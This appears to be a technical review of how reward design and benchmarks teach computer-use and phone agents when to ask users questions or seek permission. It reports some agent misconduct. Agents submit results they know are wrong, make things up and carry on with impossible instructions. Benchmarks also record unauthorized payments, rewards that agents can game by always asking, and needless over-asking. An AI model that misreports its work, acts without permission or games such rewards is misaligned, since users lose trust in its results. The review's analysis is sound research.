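With r = 0.9, d = 0.2 and k = 3, w is 0.42, so acting is now better than abstaining at any p. Asking is better than acting when (p′ − p)(1 − w) exceeds c. With p′ = 0.95 and c = 0.1, the agent should ask when p is below 0.78. If it cannot undo the deletion, w is −3, and it should ask when p is below 0.925. A single penalty for all wrong steps will make the agent too cautious in one app or too bold in the other.

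Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories ignore how much errors differ in size. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that later tool calls or transactions can also amplify an error. A developer could give the agent a higher confidence target for steps it cannot undo, but the agent would have to recognize those steps, and none of the confidence-target experiments tested this.

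The reward must also depend on the steps the agent took. If a program checks only the final state, an agent that deletes the wrong photo, restores it and then deletes the right one earns the same reward as an agent that made no mistake. That may be acceptable for a photo in a recycling bin. But if an agent sends a message to the wrong person and then deletes it, the final state could look correct even though the recipient has already read the message.

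Another difference concerns information that only the user has. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a person who asks about phones but means landlines, so the error can't be detected from the question and answer alone. Their definition of an error excludes such cases, and they mention asking questions only as one of several ways to express uncertainty. Instructions to computer-use agents often leave out this kind of information. Training an agent to handle these gaps requires a simulated user with a definite intention hidden from the agent, and a reward that checks the result against that intention.

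Permission needs a separate rule, because raising k only raises the threshold. If success earns 1, the developer can subtract more than 1 whenever the agent takes a protected step without permission, whether or not the step turns out well. Acting without permission then earns a negative reward even at p = 1.

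## Reinforcement-learning experiments on asking

Ai and colleagues at Alibaba trained InquireMobile, a phone agent, to ask the user questions, first with examples and then with rewards on its own attempts. They also tested each stage alone, which shows what the reward adds to the examples. Three other experiments reward questions more precisely, but they use code, databases, tables and photographs rather than app screens.

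### The data behind InquireMobile

People used apps on real phones without a set task and collected 80,345 screenshots. Annotators picked out 975 where an agent should involve its user. For each, they wrote an instruction that an agent could be carrying out on that screen. GPT-4o drafted the agent's reasoning and its message to the user, and the annotators corrected both.

The 975 examples cover all three reasons for deferring, and the correct action in each is call_user. The largest category, with 571 examples, is "intent confirmation", which covers vague instructions but also pop-ups and advertisements. Another 145 involve logins or app permissions, and only 52 involve risks such as payments and deletions. The rest combine several reasons or fit none of these categories.

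The researchers added 3,000 ordinary examples in which the agent should act alone, so the agent should ask a question in about a quarter of the training examples. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on the data twice with supervised fine-tuning and then twice with GRPO. During GRPO, the model made four attempts at each example.

### A reward for matching the annotator

The GRPO stage scores each output by comparing it with the annotated next action:

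reward = format + action type + arguments

The format term is 1 if the output has the required structure and −1 if it doesn't. The action-type term is 1 if the agent chose the same kind of action as the annotator and 0 otherwise. For a click, the argument term is 1 if the click lands on the right element. For a question, it is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the wording overlaps with the annotator's. These are the rewards for correctly formatted outputs on two screens:

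| Annotated action | Agent's output | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before paying | Asks in the annotator's words | 3 |
| Ask before paying | Asks in other words, with an overlap of 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Ask before paying | Presses "Pay" | 1 |
| Open a menu | Opens the menu | 3 |
| Open a menu | Clicks the wrong button | 2 |
| Open a menu | Asks a needless question | 1 |

An unauthorized payment earns the same reward as a needless question. The reward also favors guessing when the agent doesn't understand the interface. If the agent knows it has to click one of four buttons but not which one, a random click earns an average of 2.25, while a question earns 1.

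Suppose the agent cannot tell whether a screen calls for a question, and the chance that it does is x. If its clicks land correctly with probability g and its questions have a word overlap of w, asking earns more when

x > (1 + g) / (2 + g + w)

With g = 0.8 and w = 0.3, the threshold is 58%, no matter how serious a mistake would be. In the earlier photo example, where a mistake wasted 20 minutes, asking was worthwhile when the chance of being wrong was above 10%.

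Word overlap is also a poor measure of a question's quality. The researchers use BLEU, a machine-translation score that compares runs of one to four words. In one of their illustrations, the annotated message is "Call the user to login Instagram" and the agent writes "Ask the user to sign in to Instagram." The two messages mean the same but share no run of four words, so standard BLEU, without smoothing, would give the agent's message a 0. A question that names the wrong amount of money could score close to 1 if the rest of the sentence matched.

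The reward doesn't depend on the user's reply either, so an agent can earn 3 for its question without receiving an answer, using it, or finishing the task.

### Each stage alone and both together

Ai and colleagues tested the agent on an emulator and two phones with 190 new instructions, half in Chinese and half in English. GPT-4o judged whether the agent completed the task and whether it made a correct inquiry at an appropriate time. The second judgment gives the inquiry success rate. About 200 people recruited in places like stations, schools and shopping malls also rated the agents from 0 to 5.

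| Training | Inquiry success | Task success | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.65% | 2.65% | 1.10 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 27.9% | 2.15% | 1.45 |
| GRPO only | 5.3% | 5.8% | 1.45 |
| Both | 52.6% | 7.9% | 2.25 |

GRPO alone hardly taught the model to ask, probably because the untrained model produced so few questions to reinforce. If it asked in 2.65% of its attempts, about 90% of the groups of four attempts would contain no question. If it asked in 27.9%, the rate reached after fine-tuning, only 27% of the groups would contain none. Both rates are inquiry success rates, which only roughly indicate how often the model asked during training, but they fit the earlier argument for starting with examples.

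The gain in completed tasks is much smaller than the gain in inquiries. The fully trained agent made a correct inquiry in 100 of the 190 tests but completed only 15 tasks, so at least 85 correct inquiries did not lead to a finished task. The agent often clicked in the wrong place, opened the wrong app or misread an icon. The best comparison system, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the AppAgent framework, completed 12 tasks. A difference of three tasks is too small to show that asking made the agent better at completing tasks.

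### Over-asking after the first stage

Supervised fine-tuning raised inquiry success from 2.65% to 27.9% and slightly lowered task success. The researchers reviewed these runs by hand and found that the agent often asked for confirmation when the user wanted it to go ahead. The extra requests also led it to take unproductive steps. Human raters complained that the agent's repeated requests were redundant and did not help finish the task.

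The ratings suggest that users care about more than whether an agent asks. GUI-R1-3B, an existing agent with an inquiry success rate of 5.8%, averaged a rating of 1.80, compared with 1.45 for the fine-tuned agent, which asked far more often. GUI-R1-3B also completed more tasks, so the fine-tuned agent's lower rating could reflect annoyance at its questions, its failures, or both. The fully trained agent had the highest rating, 2.25, which is still below the middle of the scale.

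Ai and colleagues attribute the over-asking to supervised training, which doesn't expose the agent to the complexity of real devices or teach it which questions are necessary. They say GRPO then reduces the unnecessary questions. This is plausible, because a needless question gets a negative advantage when the other attempts on the same screen click correctly.

But the supervised examples also included 3,000 screens where the correct output was an ordinary action, and the GRPO reward used the same kind of annotation. The second stage also gave the model more training, so a comparison with longer supervised training would have shown how much of the improvement came from the reward.

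The inquiry success rate does not measure whether needless questions became rarer. The judging prompt defines success as using call_user at a suitable step, so an agent that asked at every step would also succeed. Two standard collections of phone tasks, AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey, give a better indication. Their recordings contain no questions, so if the agent could still ask in these tests, every question would count as the wrong type of action.

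The fully trained agent chose the recorded type of action on 91.0% of AndroidControl steps when the instruction spelled out each step, on 71.9% when it gave only the overall goal, and on 72.4% of GUI-Odyssey steps. Needless questions can therefore make up at most 9% of steps with step-by-step instructions and about 28% in the other two settings. The true shares are probably much lower, since the agent also makes other mistakes. The researchers did not test the fine-tuned agent on these tasks before GRPO, so they could not measure how much GRPO reduced its needless questions.

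### Instructions designed to need a question

All 190 test instructions were written to create uncertainty. Some are closer to remarks than instructions. In a published example, the user says that one of their socks is torn. InquireMobile asks whether they want to buy socks or search for related content. The user replies that they want to search for socks on the shopping app Taobao, and InquireMobile completes the search. The untrained model gets stuck on the first screen.

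Asking is reasonable there, but other test cases reward questions that a capable agent wouldn't need to ask. For the English tests, the researchers moved Amazon Shopping, Microsoft Word and YouTube into a folder or onto a later home screen to make them hard for the agent to find. An agent could find the app by swiping or opening the folder, which takes less effort than involving the user, but it would then fail the inquiry measure despite completing the task.

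An agent that asked the user something in every task would score well on this benchmark. Testing whether InquireMobile asks only when necessary would require similar instructions that need no question, such as "Search for socks on Taobao" paired with the remark about the torn sock.

### Gaps that appear during the work

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, penalize irrelevant questions directly. Their benchmark has 150 software repairs and 150 database queries, with no graphical interface. Annotators at Scale AI, a data company, started with complete tasks and added three to five blockers to each, which are gaps that prevent a correct solution. The benchmark has 1,131 blockers, an average of 3.8 per task.

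About 42% of blockers are missing information, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. In one database task, the agent has to count "quick pit stops" in motor races, but nothing defines how short a quick stop is. Another is a request for schools in northern California, but it names schools in the south.

The annotators required each blocker to have a single exact resolution and rejected any that an agent could resolve by guessing, searching or using a common default. Exploration therefore cannot supply the missing detail, which rules out needless questions like those in InquireBench about apps inside folders.

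An agent still has to explore its environment to notice that an instruction is incomplete. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the blockers when it had normal access to the databases, but only 11% when it could read the task and ask questions without inspecting them. For example, an instruction that mentions the "overall" rating can look complete until the agent finds seven columns that might hold it.

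The agent asks through a tool called ask_human. The language model Llama-3.3-70B compares the question with the list of blockers for that task. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored resolution; otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". Measured against human judgments, the model's decisions had 97% precision and 91% recall.

The tool gives credit for only one blocker per question and treats very broad questions as irrelevant. This stops an agent from asking "What else should I know?" and receiving everything. The same rules would give little credit to BlueLM-GUI, which is meant to ask for all missing information at once, even though asking this way interrupts a person less.

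### How Ask-F1 scores questions

For a task with B blockers, the two parts of the score are

precision = relevant questions / all questions

recall = blockers resolved / B

Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Trinh and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%.

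If every relevant question resolves a different blocker, an agent that resolves r of B blockers with n questions has an Ask-F1 of 2r / (n + B). Another question raises the expected score only if its chance of being relevant exceeds half the current score. This threshold rises as the agent gets better at asking, from 20% at a score of 40% to 40% at a score of 80%.

### Performance with and without complete information

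The researchers compared how often the models solved tasks when given every resolution at the start and when they had to ask. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Databases: full information → must ask | Databases: Ask-F1 | Code: full information → must ask | Code: Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% → 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% → 2.0% | 33.2% |
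| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% → 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% → 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% → 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% → 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% → 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% → 9.4% | 29.9% |

The models could solve most of the tasks once they had the missing details, but they usually failed to get all of those details. The GPT models asked too few questions. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.7 questions per database task, though these tasks had about four blockers each. Gemini averaged 6.6, but only 36% of its questions were relevant.

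The drop is also large because an agent is supposed to resolve every blocker to pass. If it had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would resolve all four at least once 36% of the time, which is close to Claude's 39.3% on database tasks. An agent can therefore notice most of what is missing and still fail most tasks, so Ask-F1 measures partial progress better than the pass rate does.

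In a longer ranking that includes newer models, GPT-5.5 had the highest combined Ask-F1, 53%. It solved 32% of the coding tasks and 27% of the database tasks. Its recall was 55% on code and 52% on databases, so it missed nearly half of the blockers.

The failures also show that an agent can notice a problem without acting on it. In 8 of 20 database failures where Claude pursued the wrong goal or made something up, it had evidence that its result was wrong but submitted it anyway, even though it could have asked. Huang and colleagues also described computer-use agents that identified an impossible instruction and carried on.

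### Training with a reward for relevant questions

Trinh and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, holding out 30 tasks of each kind for testing. The reward has these parts:

- +0.3 for each question that targets an unresolved blocker
- −0.1 for each question that is irrelevant or repeats a resolved blocker
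- at the end, the share of the task's blockers that the agent found

None of these terms rewards solving the task. The researchers chose this reward because Ask-F1 gives a single score at the end, but the model needs to learn which questions were useful.

With four blockers, finding another one earns 0.3 immediately and 0.25 at the end, for a total of 0.55. If the chance that a question finds one is p, asking pays when

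0.55p − 0.1(1 − p) > 0

This gives p > 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. The threshold is about 14% with three blockers and 17% with five. It stays the same however many irrelevant questions the agent has already asked, unlike the threshold for improving Ask-F1.

The training reward and Ask-F1 can therefore disagree about which attempt is better. These figures are for a task with four blockers:

| Attempt | Training reward | Ask-F1 |
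|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 0 | 0% |
| Asks 2 questions, both relevant | 1.1 | 67% |
| Asks 14 questions, 4 of them relevant | 1.2 | 44% |
| Asks 4 questions, all relevant | 2.2 | 100% |

The reward is slightly higher for asking 14 questions than for asking two, because finding the last two blockers outweighs the penalty for ten irrelevant questions. That may be reasonable when missing any blocker ruins the task, but a person using a phone would probably stop answering long before the fourteenth question.

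After training, precision and recall both improved on held-out tasks of the same kind, and the model solved more of them. Training on database tasks also improved results on coding tasks, and training on coding tasks improved results on database tasks, though these gains were smaller. The paper shows the gains in a chart but doesn't give the values in its text. Each domain has 30 test tasks, so one extra success raises the pass rate by more than 3 percentage points.

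The researchers call the transfer between domains their strongest evidence that the model learned a general ability to recognize uncertainty it cannot resolve alone. The rise in precision supports this interpretation, since a model that had only learned to ask more would tend to ask more irrelevant questions. But the two domains use the same tool and rules for what counts as a relevant question. The model could have learned to write the narrow, specific questions that the tool accepts, which would raise precision in both domains without improving its judgment of when it needs to ask.

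A more basic limit is that every task has at least three blockers, so a model can learn to assume that every task has gaps and keep looking until it finds them. On a task with no blockers, this habit would produce only needless questions. Ask-F1 cannot score such a task because recall would be zero divided by zero. Adding tasks without blockers would therefore require a separate penalty for asking questions on them.

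### Rewarding what the answer contributes

A relevant clarifying question can still be too vague to help. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) introduces CIGAsk, a method that rewards a clarifying question according to how much the user's reply helps a model find the correct answer. The experiments use written questions about tables and texts, and many of these questions need no clarification.

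In one example, the user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, but the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. One model asks for more context, but the simulated user only repeats the question, and the model gives a wrong figure. The CIGAsk model asks which period the user means, learns that it is the end of 2019, and gives the correct figure.

To measure the difference, the method uses a frozen copy of the model, which doesn't change during training. It calculates how likely this copy is to produce the correct answer with the user's reply in the conversation and with the reply removed:

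information gain = log P(correct answer with the reply) − log P(correct answer without it)

The reward is 0.3 times this gain. If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39, and the reward is 0.42. If the reply leaves the probability unchanged, the reward is 0. The method limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2 so that one question cannot dominate.

Scoring questions with a frozen copy of the model keeps the scale from shifting as the model changes during training. When Li and colleagues used the current model instead, the share of ambiguous queries on which it asked a question fell from 87.3% to 23.3%.

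Plain GRPO can reinforce a useless question along with the rest of a successful attempt, so CIGAsk treats information gain separately. It compares each question's gain with the gains of other questions in the same group and applies the result only to that question. A vague question can therefore receive a negative adjustment even if the final answer is right.

### A separate reward for deciding to ask

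Information gain can only reward questions that the model asks, so CIGAsk also uses labels that mark each query as ambiguous or clear:

| Query | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

If the chance that a query is ambiguous is x, an agent earns an average of 0.6x − 0.3 from this term by asking and −0.3x by staying silent, so asking is better when x exceeds one third. Unlike AgentAsk's effect term, this reward is lower for a needless question than for silence.

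The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 1,300 conversations and then trained it with GRPO, using GPT-4o as a simulated user that knew the hidden intention. The main test has 1,952 queries on financial tables. The answer score in the table measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Training | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score | Answer score after asking |
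|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0% | 0% | 0.581 | – |
| GRPO, rewarding only the final answer | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 | 0.657 |
| With information gain only | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 | 0.733 |
| With ambiguity labels only | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 | 0.700 |
| With both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 | 0.768 |

A model rewarded only for its final answer learned to ask for clarification on fewer than one in ten ambiguous queries, although a simulated user was available to reply. In principle, this reward encourages useful questions, but the model almost never asked any at the start of training, and a final score gives it little information about which question helped.

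The ambiguity labels had the largest effect on when the model asked, while information gain made the answers after a question more accurate. Without information gain, a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model learned to ask at about the same rate but not to get useful answers, and its answer score after a question fell to nearly zero.

The best version still asks many unnecessary questions. About 16% of the queries in the dataset are ambiguous. If the test has the same mix, then out of 100 queries the model asks for clarification on roughly 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so about 61% of its questions are unnecessary. With ambiguity labels alone, the figure is 53%.

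Adding information gain improved the answers but also led to more needless questions. Even when a query is clear, asking a question can improve a weak model's accuracy if the reply points it toward the right part of the table, although a better model wouldn't need to ask.

The starting model made a large difference. When Li and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma-2-9B, it asked on 81.3% of ambiguous queries but only 3.1% of clear ones. With the same mix of queries, about 17% of its questions would be needless, which would make it much less tiring to use than the Qwen model. Its answer score was 0.774, close to the Qwen model's 0.795. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance may explain part of the difference.

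The model also learned less when the simulated user was unreliable. A 7-billion-parameter simulated user gave replies consistent with the hidden intention in all eight cases the researchers checked, and the results stayed close to those with GPT-4o. A 3-billion-parameter one did so in only one of the eight. With that simulator, the model asked on 46.2% of ambiguous queries, and its answer score fell to 0.677. Asking less often is partly rational, since a question has little value if the reply is usually wrong. But an agent trained that way would ask too rarely when a reliable person was available.

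### Separating when to ask from what to ask

CIGAsk trains one model to make both decisions, while *Clarify or Answer* (Cao, Wen and Wang, 2026) divides them between separately trained parts of a system. The system answers questions about photographs where the answer may depend on something outside the picture. For example, whether a car may drive on the left depends on the country.

A controller decides whether to ask or answer. If it chooses to ask, a separate question writer produces the question, and an answering model uses the reply. The controller learns from labeled examples, half of which need a question. The question writer learns through GRPO, using only cases that need a question. This separation is meant to keep training in writing good questions from also making the controller ask more often.

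The writer gets rewards for a concise question that targets the missing context, differs from the original question, and resembles one written by a person. It also gets +0.5 if the reply changes the system's final answer and −0.3 if it doesn't. It gets the +0.5 even if a misleading reply changes a correct answer to a wrong one. CIGAsk avoids this by measuring support for the correct answer.

The controller based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 59.5% to 70.2% accuracy with training. Its precision and recall imply the following counts for 42 cases that needed a question and 42 that didn't:

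| Controller | Asked when needed | Asked when not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 16 of 42 (38%) | 8 of 42 (19%) |
| Trained | 35 of 42 (83%) | 18 of 42 (43%) |

Training greatly reduced missed questions but more than doubled needless ones. On ClearVQA, a set with other kinds of visual ambiguity, the trained controller asked in 80.5% of the cases that needed a question and, judging from its precision and accuracy, in about 75% of those that didn't. Its F1 score was 0.631, which Cao and colleagues cite as evidence that it had learned general patterns. The score is weak evidence that the controller asked selectively, because one that always asked would score 0.667 on the same balanced set.

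The question writer improved more clearly. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the quality of the 7-billion-parameter system's questions at 0.50 before training, 0.71 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.88 after GRPO. The human ratings matter because the automatic quality measure is also one of the training rewards.

On ClearVQA, the full system answered 34.5% of questions correctly, compared with 20.5% for a version that always asked the user first. The controller answered without asking in only about 22% of cases. That could explain the whole gain only if answering directly in those cases was right 62 percentage points more often than asking first, so other differences between the runs probably contributed. A controller that always made the right decision about asking would have raised accuracy to 41.8%, which still leaves more than half the answers wrong.

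One reason is that the simulated user, GPT-4o, does not know the hidden fact and makes up a plausible reply from the photograph and the question. Even a well-chosen question about the country may therefore get a wrong answer. A deployed agent could realistically face the same problem, but it makes it harder to tell whether the agent asked a bad question or received a bad answer.

Separating the two decisions still has a practical advantage for computer use, because a developer could make the controller stricter if users complained about interruptions and leave the question writer unchanged. But the controller decides before the question is written, so it may involve the user when the best available question is too vague to help.

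### Asking while operating live apps

InquireMobile's reward covers the agent's behavior only up to its question. A computer-use agent can learn more from a reply if it then continues the task, because the reward can be based on the result. If the agent asks which photo to delete, receives the wrong answer and deletes the wrong photo, that reward can reflect all three events.

The *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) describes a phone agent whose training includes user interaction and online reinforcement learning, where the agent practices in a running environment. The agent can tap the screen, involve the user, or call outside software tools. The report lists user interaction and online reinforcement learning as separate parts of the method, so their presence in one system is not evidence that rewards taught the agent when to ask.

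### What the designs have in common

The four experiments differ in what makes a question earn more and in how often silence is the right choice during training.

| Method | A question earns more if | Training cases that need no question | Measured rate of needless asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| InquireMobile | It matches the annotator's choice and wording | 75% | None |
| HiL-Bench training | It targets a listed gap | 0% | None on complete tasks |
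| CIGAsk, 7B Qwen | The query is ambiguous and the reply supports the correct answer | 84% | 26% of clear queries |
| Clarify-or-Answer, 7B Qwen | It targets the missing context and changes the answer | 50%, for the controller only | 43% of clear cases |

Supervised examples prepared the models to ask but did not reliably set how often they asked. After this stage, InquireMobile asked too much and the CIGAsk model did not ask at all. Reinforcement learning then greatly increased correctly timed questions for both models. The strongest results came from rewards that used labels for whether a question was needed, rather than task success alone.

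Models need different feedback to learn when to ask and what to ask. In CIGAsk, feedback from ambiguity labels mainly affected when the model asked, while feedback based on information gain made its questions more useful. In Clarify-or-Answer, GRPO improved the questions, but the controller still chose to ask when it didn't need to. A single score for successful questions would not distinguish between these two skills.

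Computer-use training could combine these signals using Navi-plus's deletion method. The method produces pairs of complete and shortened instructions, which already mark where a question is needed. Training could then use a frozen agent to compare the probability of the correct click with and without the user's reply. In the photo task, asking which end to count from would earn a bonus with six photos but not with five.

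That reward would not teach the agent to ask for permission. If the agent already knows which button pays for the headphones, a "yes" from the user adds almost no information about where to click, so paying without permission would still need a separate penalty.

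## Measuring needed and needless questions

A developer who trains an agent with any of these rewards also needs to test whether the agent's questions were worth asking. InquireMobile's test and HiL-Bench contain only tasks designed to call for a question, so neither can measure how often an agent asks when it has no reason to.

A fair test needs tasks that require a question and matched tasks that don't, so that an agent can't score well by always asking or never asking. It also needs a penalty for each question and a simulated user whose replies resemble real people's.

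### How three agents would score

Suppose a test has 50 pairs of photo tasks, each in an album of six. Each pair has an incomplete instruction, "Delete the third photo", and a complete one, "Delete the third-newest photo". One agent asks which end to count from on every task, and another never asks. A selective agent asks on 40 of the 50 incomplete instructions and 5 of the 50 complete ones. The user always answers correctly, and an agent that guesses picks the right photo half the time.

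| Measure | Always asks | Never asks | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry success rate, incomplete instructions | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Ask-F1, incomplete instructions | 100% | 0% | 89% |
| Ask-F1, all instructions pooled | 67% | 0% | 84% |
| Task success, all instructions | 100% | 75% | 95% |
| Needless-deferral rate, complete instructions | 100% | 0% | 10% |

The agent that always asks scores highest on inquiry success, task success, and Ask-F1 when every instruction has a gap. The selective agent scores higher when questions are pooled across instructions with and without gaps. An agent that never asks gets the best needless-deferral rate, so a developer has to read that rate alongside a measure of missed questions.

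The best agent also depends on how common gaps are in real use. If a wrong deletion loses 20 minutes, a question takes 1 minute, and a share b of instructions have a gap, the average loss per task in minutes is

always asks: 1

never asks: 10b

selective: 0.1 + 2.7b

In the balanced test, b is 50% and always asking loses the least time. The selective agent loses the least time when b is between about 1.4% and 33%. Anyone running a balanced test should therefore report results for each half separately, so that developers can weight them by how often their own users leave something out.

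### Tests that rule out questions

Many tests of computer use have no user. One published prompt for agents on OSWorld contains the line "DO NOT stop to request more information from users". That instruction makes sense when a program checks the result and nobody is there to reply. But an agent that would normally ask at the right moments can get the same score as one that would never ask, so a developer who chooses between versions of an agent by that score has no reason to keep the one that asks well.

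### Making sure the agent needs the user

Four benchmarks for phone agents include situations where the agent may need to ask the user a question: *MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), *AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), *VenusBench-Mobile* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) and *KnowU-Bench* (Chen and colleagues).

For 45 of MobileWorld's 201 tasks, annotators wrote a complete instruction and then removed a critical detail, such as Kevin's email address. They also checked that the address was nowhere on the phone, so the agent couldn't find it by searching. The other 156 tasks need no question, but they may also differ from these 45 in length or difficulty.

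AmbiBench comes closer to matched tasks. Sun and colleagues first decided what the user wanted, then wrote instructions at up to four levels of clarity. For one McDonald's order, the most detailed instruction describes the steps through the app. The second gives only the meal, the drink and the request for no ice, the third names only the Filet-O-Fish meal, and the fourth specifies only "a hamburger meal". The agent needs to ask the user only when given the third or fourth. Of the benchmark's 240 tasks, 108 require the agent to involve the user.

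They also made sure every detail an instruction might omit differed from the app's default. If the app preselects Coke, the user wants Coke Zero. This prevents an agent from passing a task by accepting whatever is already selected. It also makes questions more valuable than in ordinary use, where many people are happy with the default. An agent trained on such tasks could learn to ask about every preselected option.

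VenusBench-Mobile has a category for instructions that conflict with what is on the phone. For example, if the user asks the agent to delete all three notes in a folder that contains four, the agent should ask how to proceed. Another category covers vague instructions, such as when the user asks the agent to extract a zip file but doesn't say which app to use. The agent can find a suitable app itself, so asking would be needless. Comparing the two categories could show how selectively an agent asks, but Gong and colleagues score only whether the agent succeeds.

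In KnowU-Bench's 64 proactive tasks, the agent receives the time, the place and the state of the phone but no instruction, and it has to act, propose something or stay silent. The benchmark repeats each situation with four invented users. One user may want coffee ordered on arriving at the office while another wants nothing done, so the agent can't succeed by learning one response to each situation.

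### Who answers and what a question costs

Language models simulate the user in MobileWorld (GPT-4.1), AmbiBench (GPT-5) and KnowU-Bench (GPT-4o). MobileWorld's simulated user has the missing detail and is instructed to invent nothing and to decline unrelated questions. AmbiBench's simulated user replies that it has no preference when a question goes beyond its list of requirements.

If the instruction is complete, AmbiBench's simulated user answers questions with a fixed reply telling the agent to decide for itself, so the agent learns that nothing is missing. An agent could therefore ask about some detail at the start of every task to find out whether the instruction has a gap. Real users would not provide such a reliable signal, and they would soon tire of the questions.

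MobileWorld has the clearest penalty for needless questions, a score called User Interaction Quality (UIQ). On a task that needs a question, the agent earns 1 divided by the number of questions it asked if it succeeds, and 0 if it fails or asks nothing. Then

UIQ = sum of these scores / (tasks that need a question + other tasks on which the agent asked)

An agent that solves 28 of the 45 tasks with one question each scores 28/45, or 0.62, if it asks no other questions. If it also asks on all 156 other tasks, it scores 28/201, or 0.14. The formula has two weaknesses. A second question halves a task's score even if the task has two gaps, and after the first question on a task with a complete instruction, further questions on that task don't change the score.

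GPT-5 had the highest UIQ, 0.40. It solved 28 of the 45 tasks and averaged 1.11 questions per task across all 45. These figures imply that it asked questions on at most about 25 of the other 156 tasks, or 16%. The true share is lower if some of its successes took more than one question.

KnowU-Bench divides the score on each of its 86 personalized tasks by the number of questions the agent asks, or by one if it asks none, so the first question doesn't lower the score. VenusBench-Mobile doesn't penalize questions.

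AmbiBench reports the share of questions that break none of four rules. A question breaks a rule if it repeats something already settled, goes beyond what the user cares about, offers no options to choose from, or asks the user to confirm a trivial operation. The example given for the last rule is "Should I click the confirm button?" On a payment page, clicking that button spends the user's money, so the rule could penalize a justified request for permission.

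An agent can also keep its share of valid questions high by asking very few. UI-TARS-7B followed the rules in 87.2% of its questions but obtained only 12.0% of the missing information. The best version of the agent Fairy followed the rules in 73.7% of its questions and obtained 17.7% of the missing information. Sun and colleagues therefore report both figures.

### Results on the phone benchmarks

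| Tasks | Best success rate | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| MobileWorld, tasks that need a question | 62.2% | GPT-5, with another model to locate controls |
| AmbiBench, all tasks | 40.4% | Fairy, with GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash |
| KnowU-Bench, personalized tasks | 44.2% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| VenusBench-Mobile, conflicts | 13.6% | MAI-UI-8B |

These are the best results in the original papers, and newer models may do better. The VenusBench-Mobile percentages are consistent with 22 conflict tasks, of which MAI-UI-8B solved three. Gemini 3 Pro, which had the highest overall score, solved one. This two-task difference could easily be due to chance, but it might also reflect MAI-UI's training, which included interaction with users.

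Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best result on KnowU-Bench's personalized tasks and asked an average of only 0.4 questions per task. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many and solved fewer tasks. But Chen and colleagues attributed two thirds of Claude's failures on these tasks to insufficient clarification. On proactive tasks, Claude intervened when it should have stayed silent in 60% of its failures and wrongly stayed passive in 20%. A single setting that made Claude more or less willing to involve the user would improve its results on one group of tasks and probably worsen them on the other.

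The proactive tasks also have separate scores for acting when action is warranted, staying silent when it isn't, and stopping after the user says no. A different model scored highest on each, at 70.8%, 73.7% and 83.3% respectively. An overall success rate would not show these differences.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether Fairy needed its questions. They disabled its ability to ask and reran it on incomplete instructions that it had previously carried out successfully. It failed every task and met 23.8% of the requirements. The test's design explains part of the drop, because the user never wants the default and the sample contained only tasks on which asking had worked.

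### The same task from different people

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 74 website tasks. In 38 of them, the agent looks for information on live websites. In the other 36, it takes an action on a copy of a website, such as sending a job offer. For each task, GPT-5.6-terra plays four invented users who differ in age, education, income and other traits. Each user rewrites the instruction in their own words and answers up to five questions from the agent. A fifth version of the task keeps the original instruction.

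With nine models, this produced 3,330 runs. The agents received the text of each page, not screenshots, so the results reflect their decisions about whether to ask more than their ability to read a screen.

Average task completion fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the rewritten ones. The agent's failure to ask questions explains only part of this drop. In 59.9% of the runs that lost points, the agent worked on a requirement that the user had stated and still got it wrong. In 17.1%, it lost points only on requirements the user had never mentioned. On information tasks, though, 46% of the runs that lost points did so at least partly because of an unmentioned requirement.

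Another 11.2% of the runs that lost points were correct deferrals. The user had asked for a draft or a chance to review, the agent stopped as requested, and the checker recorded a failure because nothing had been submitted. A benchmark that scores only the original task therefore penalizes some deferrals that users want.

The table shows how often each model asked at least one question when the instruction was rewritten. The last column gives average completion in runs with a question minus average completion in runs of the same task without one.

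| Model | Asked on information tasks | Asked on action tasks | Difference in completion when it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 53.5% | −0.021 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 49.3% | +0.018 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 40.3% | +0.103 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.6% | 22.9% | +0.164 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.3% | 27.1% | +0.074 |
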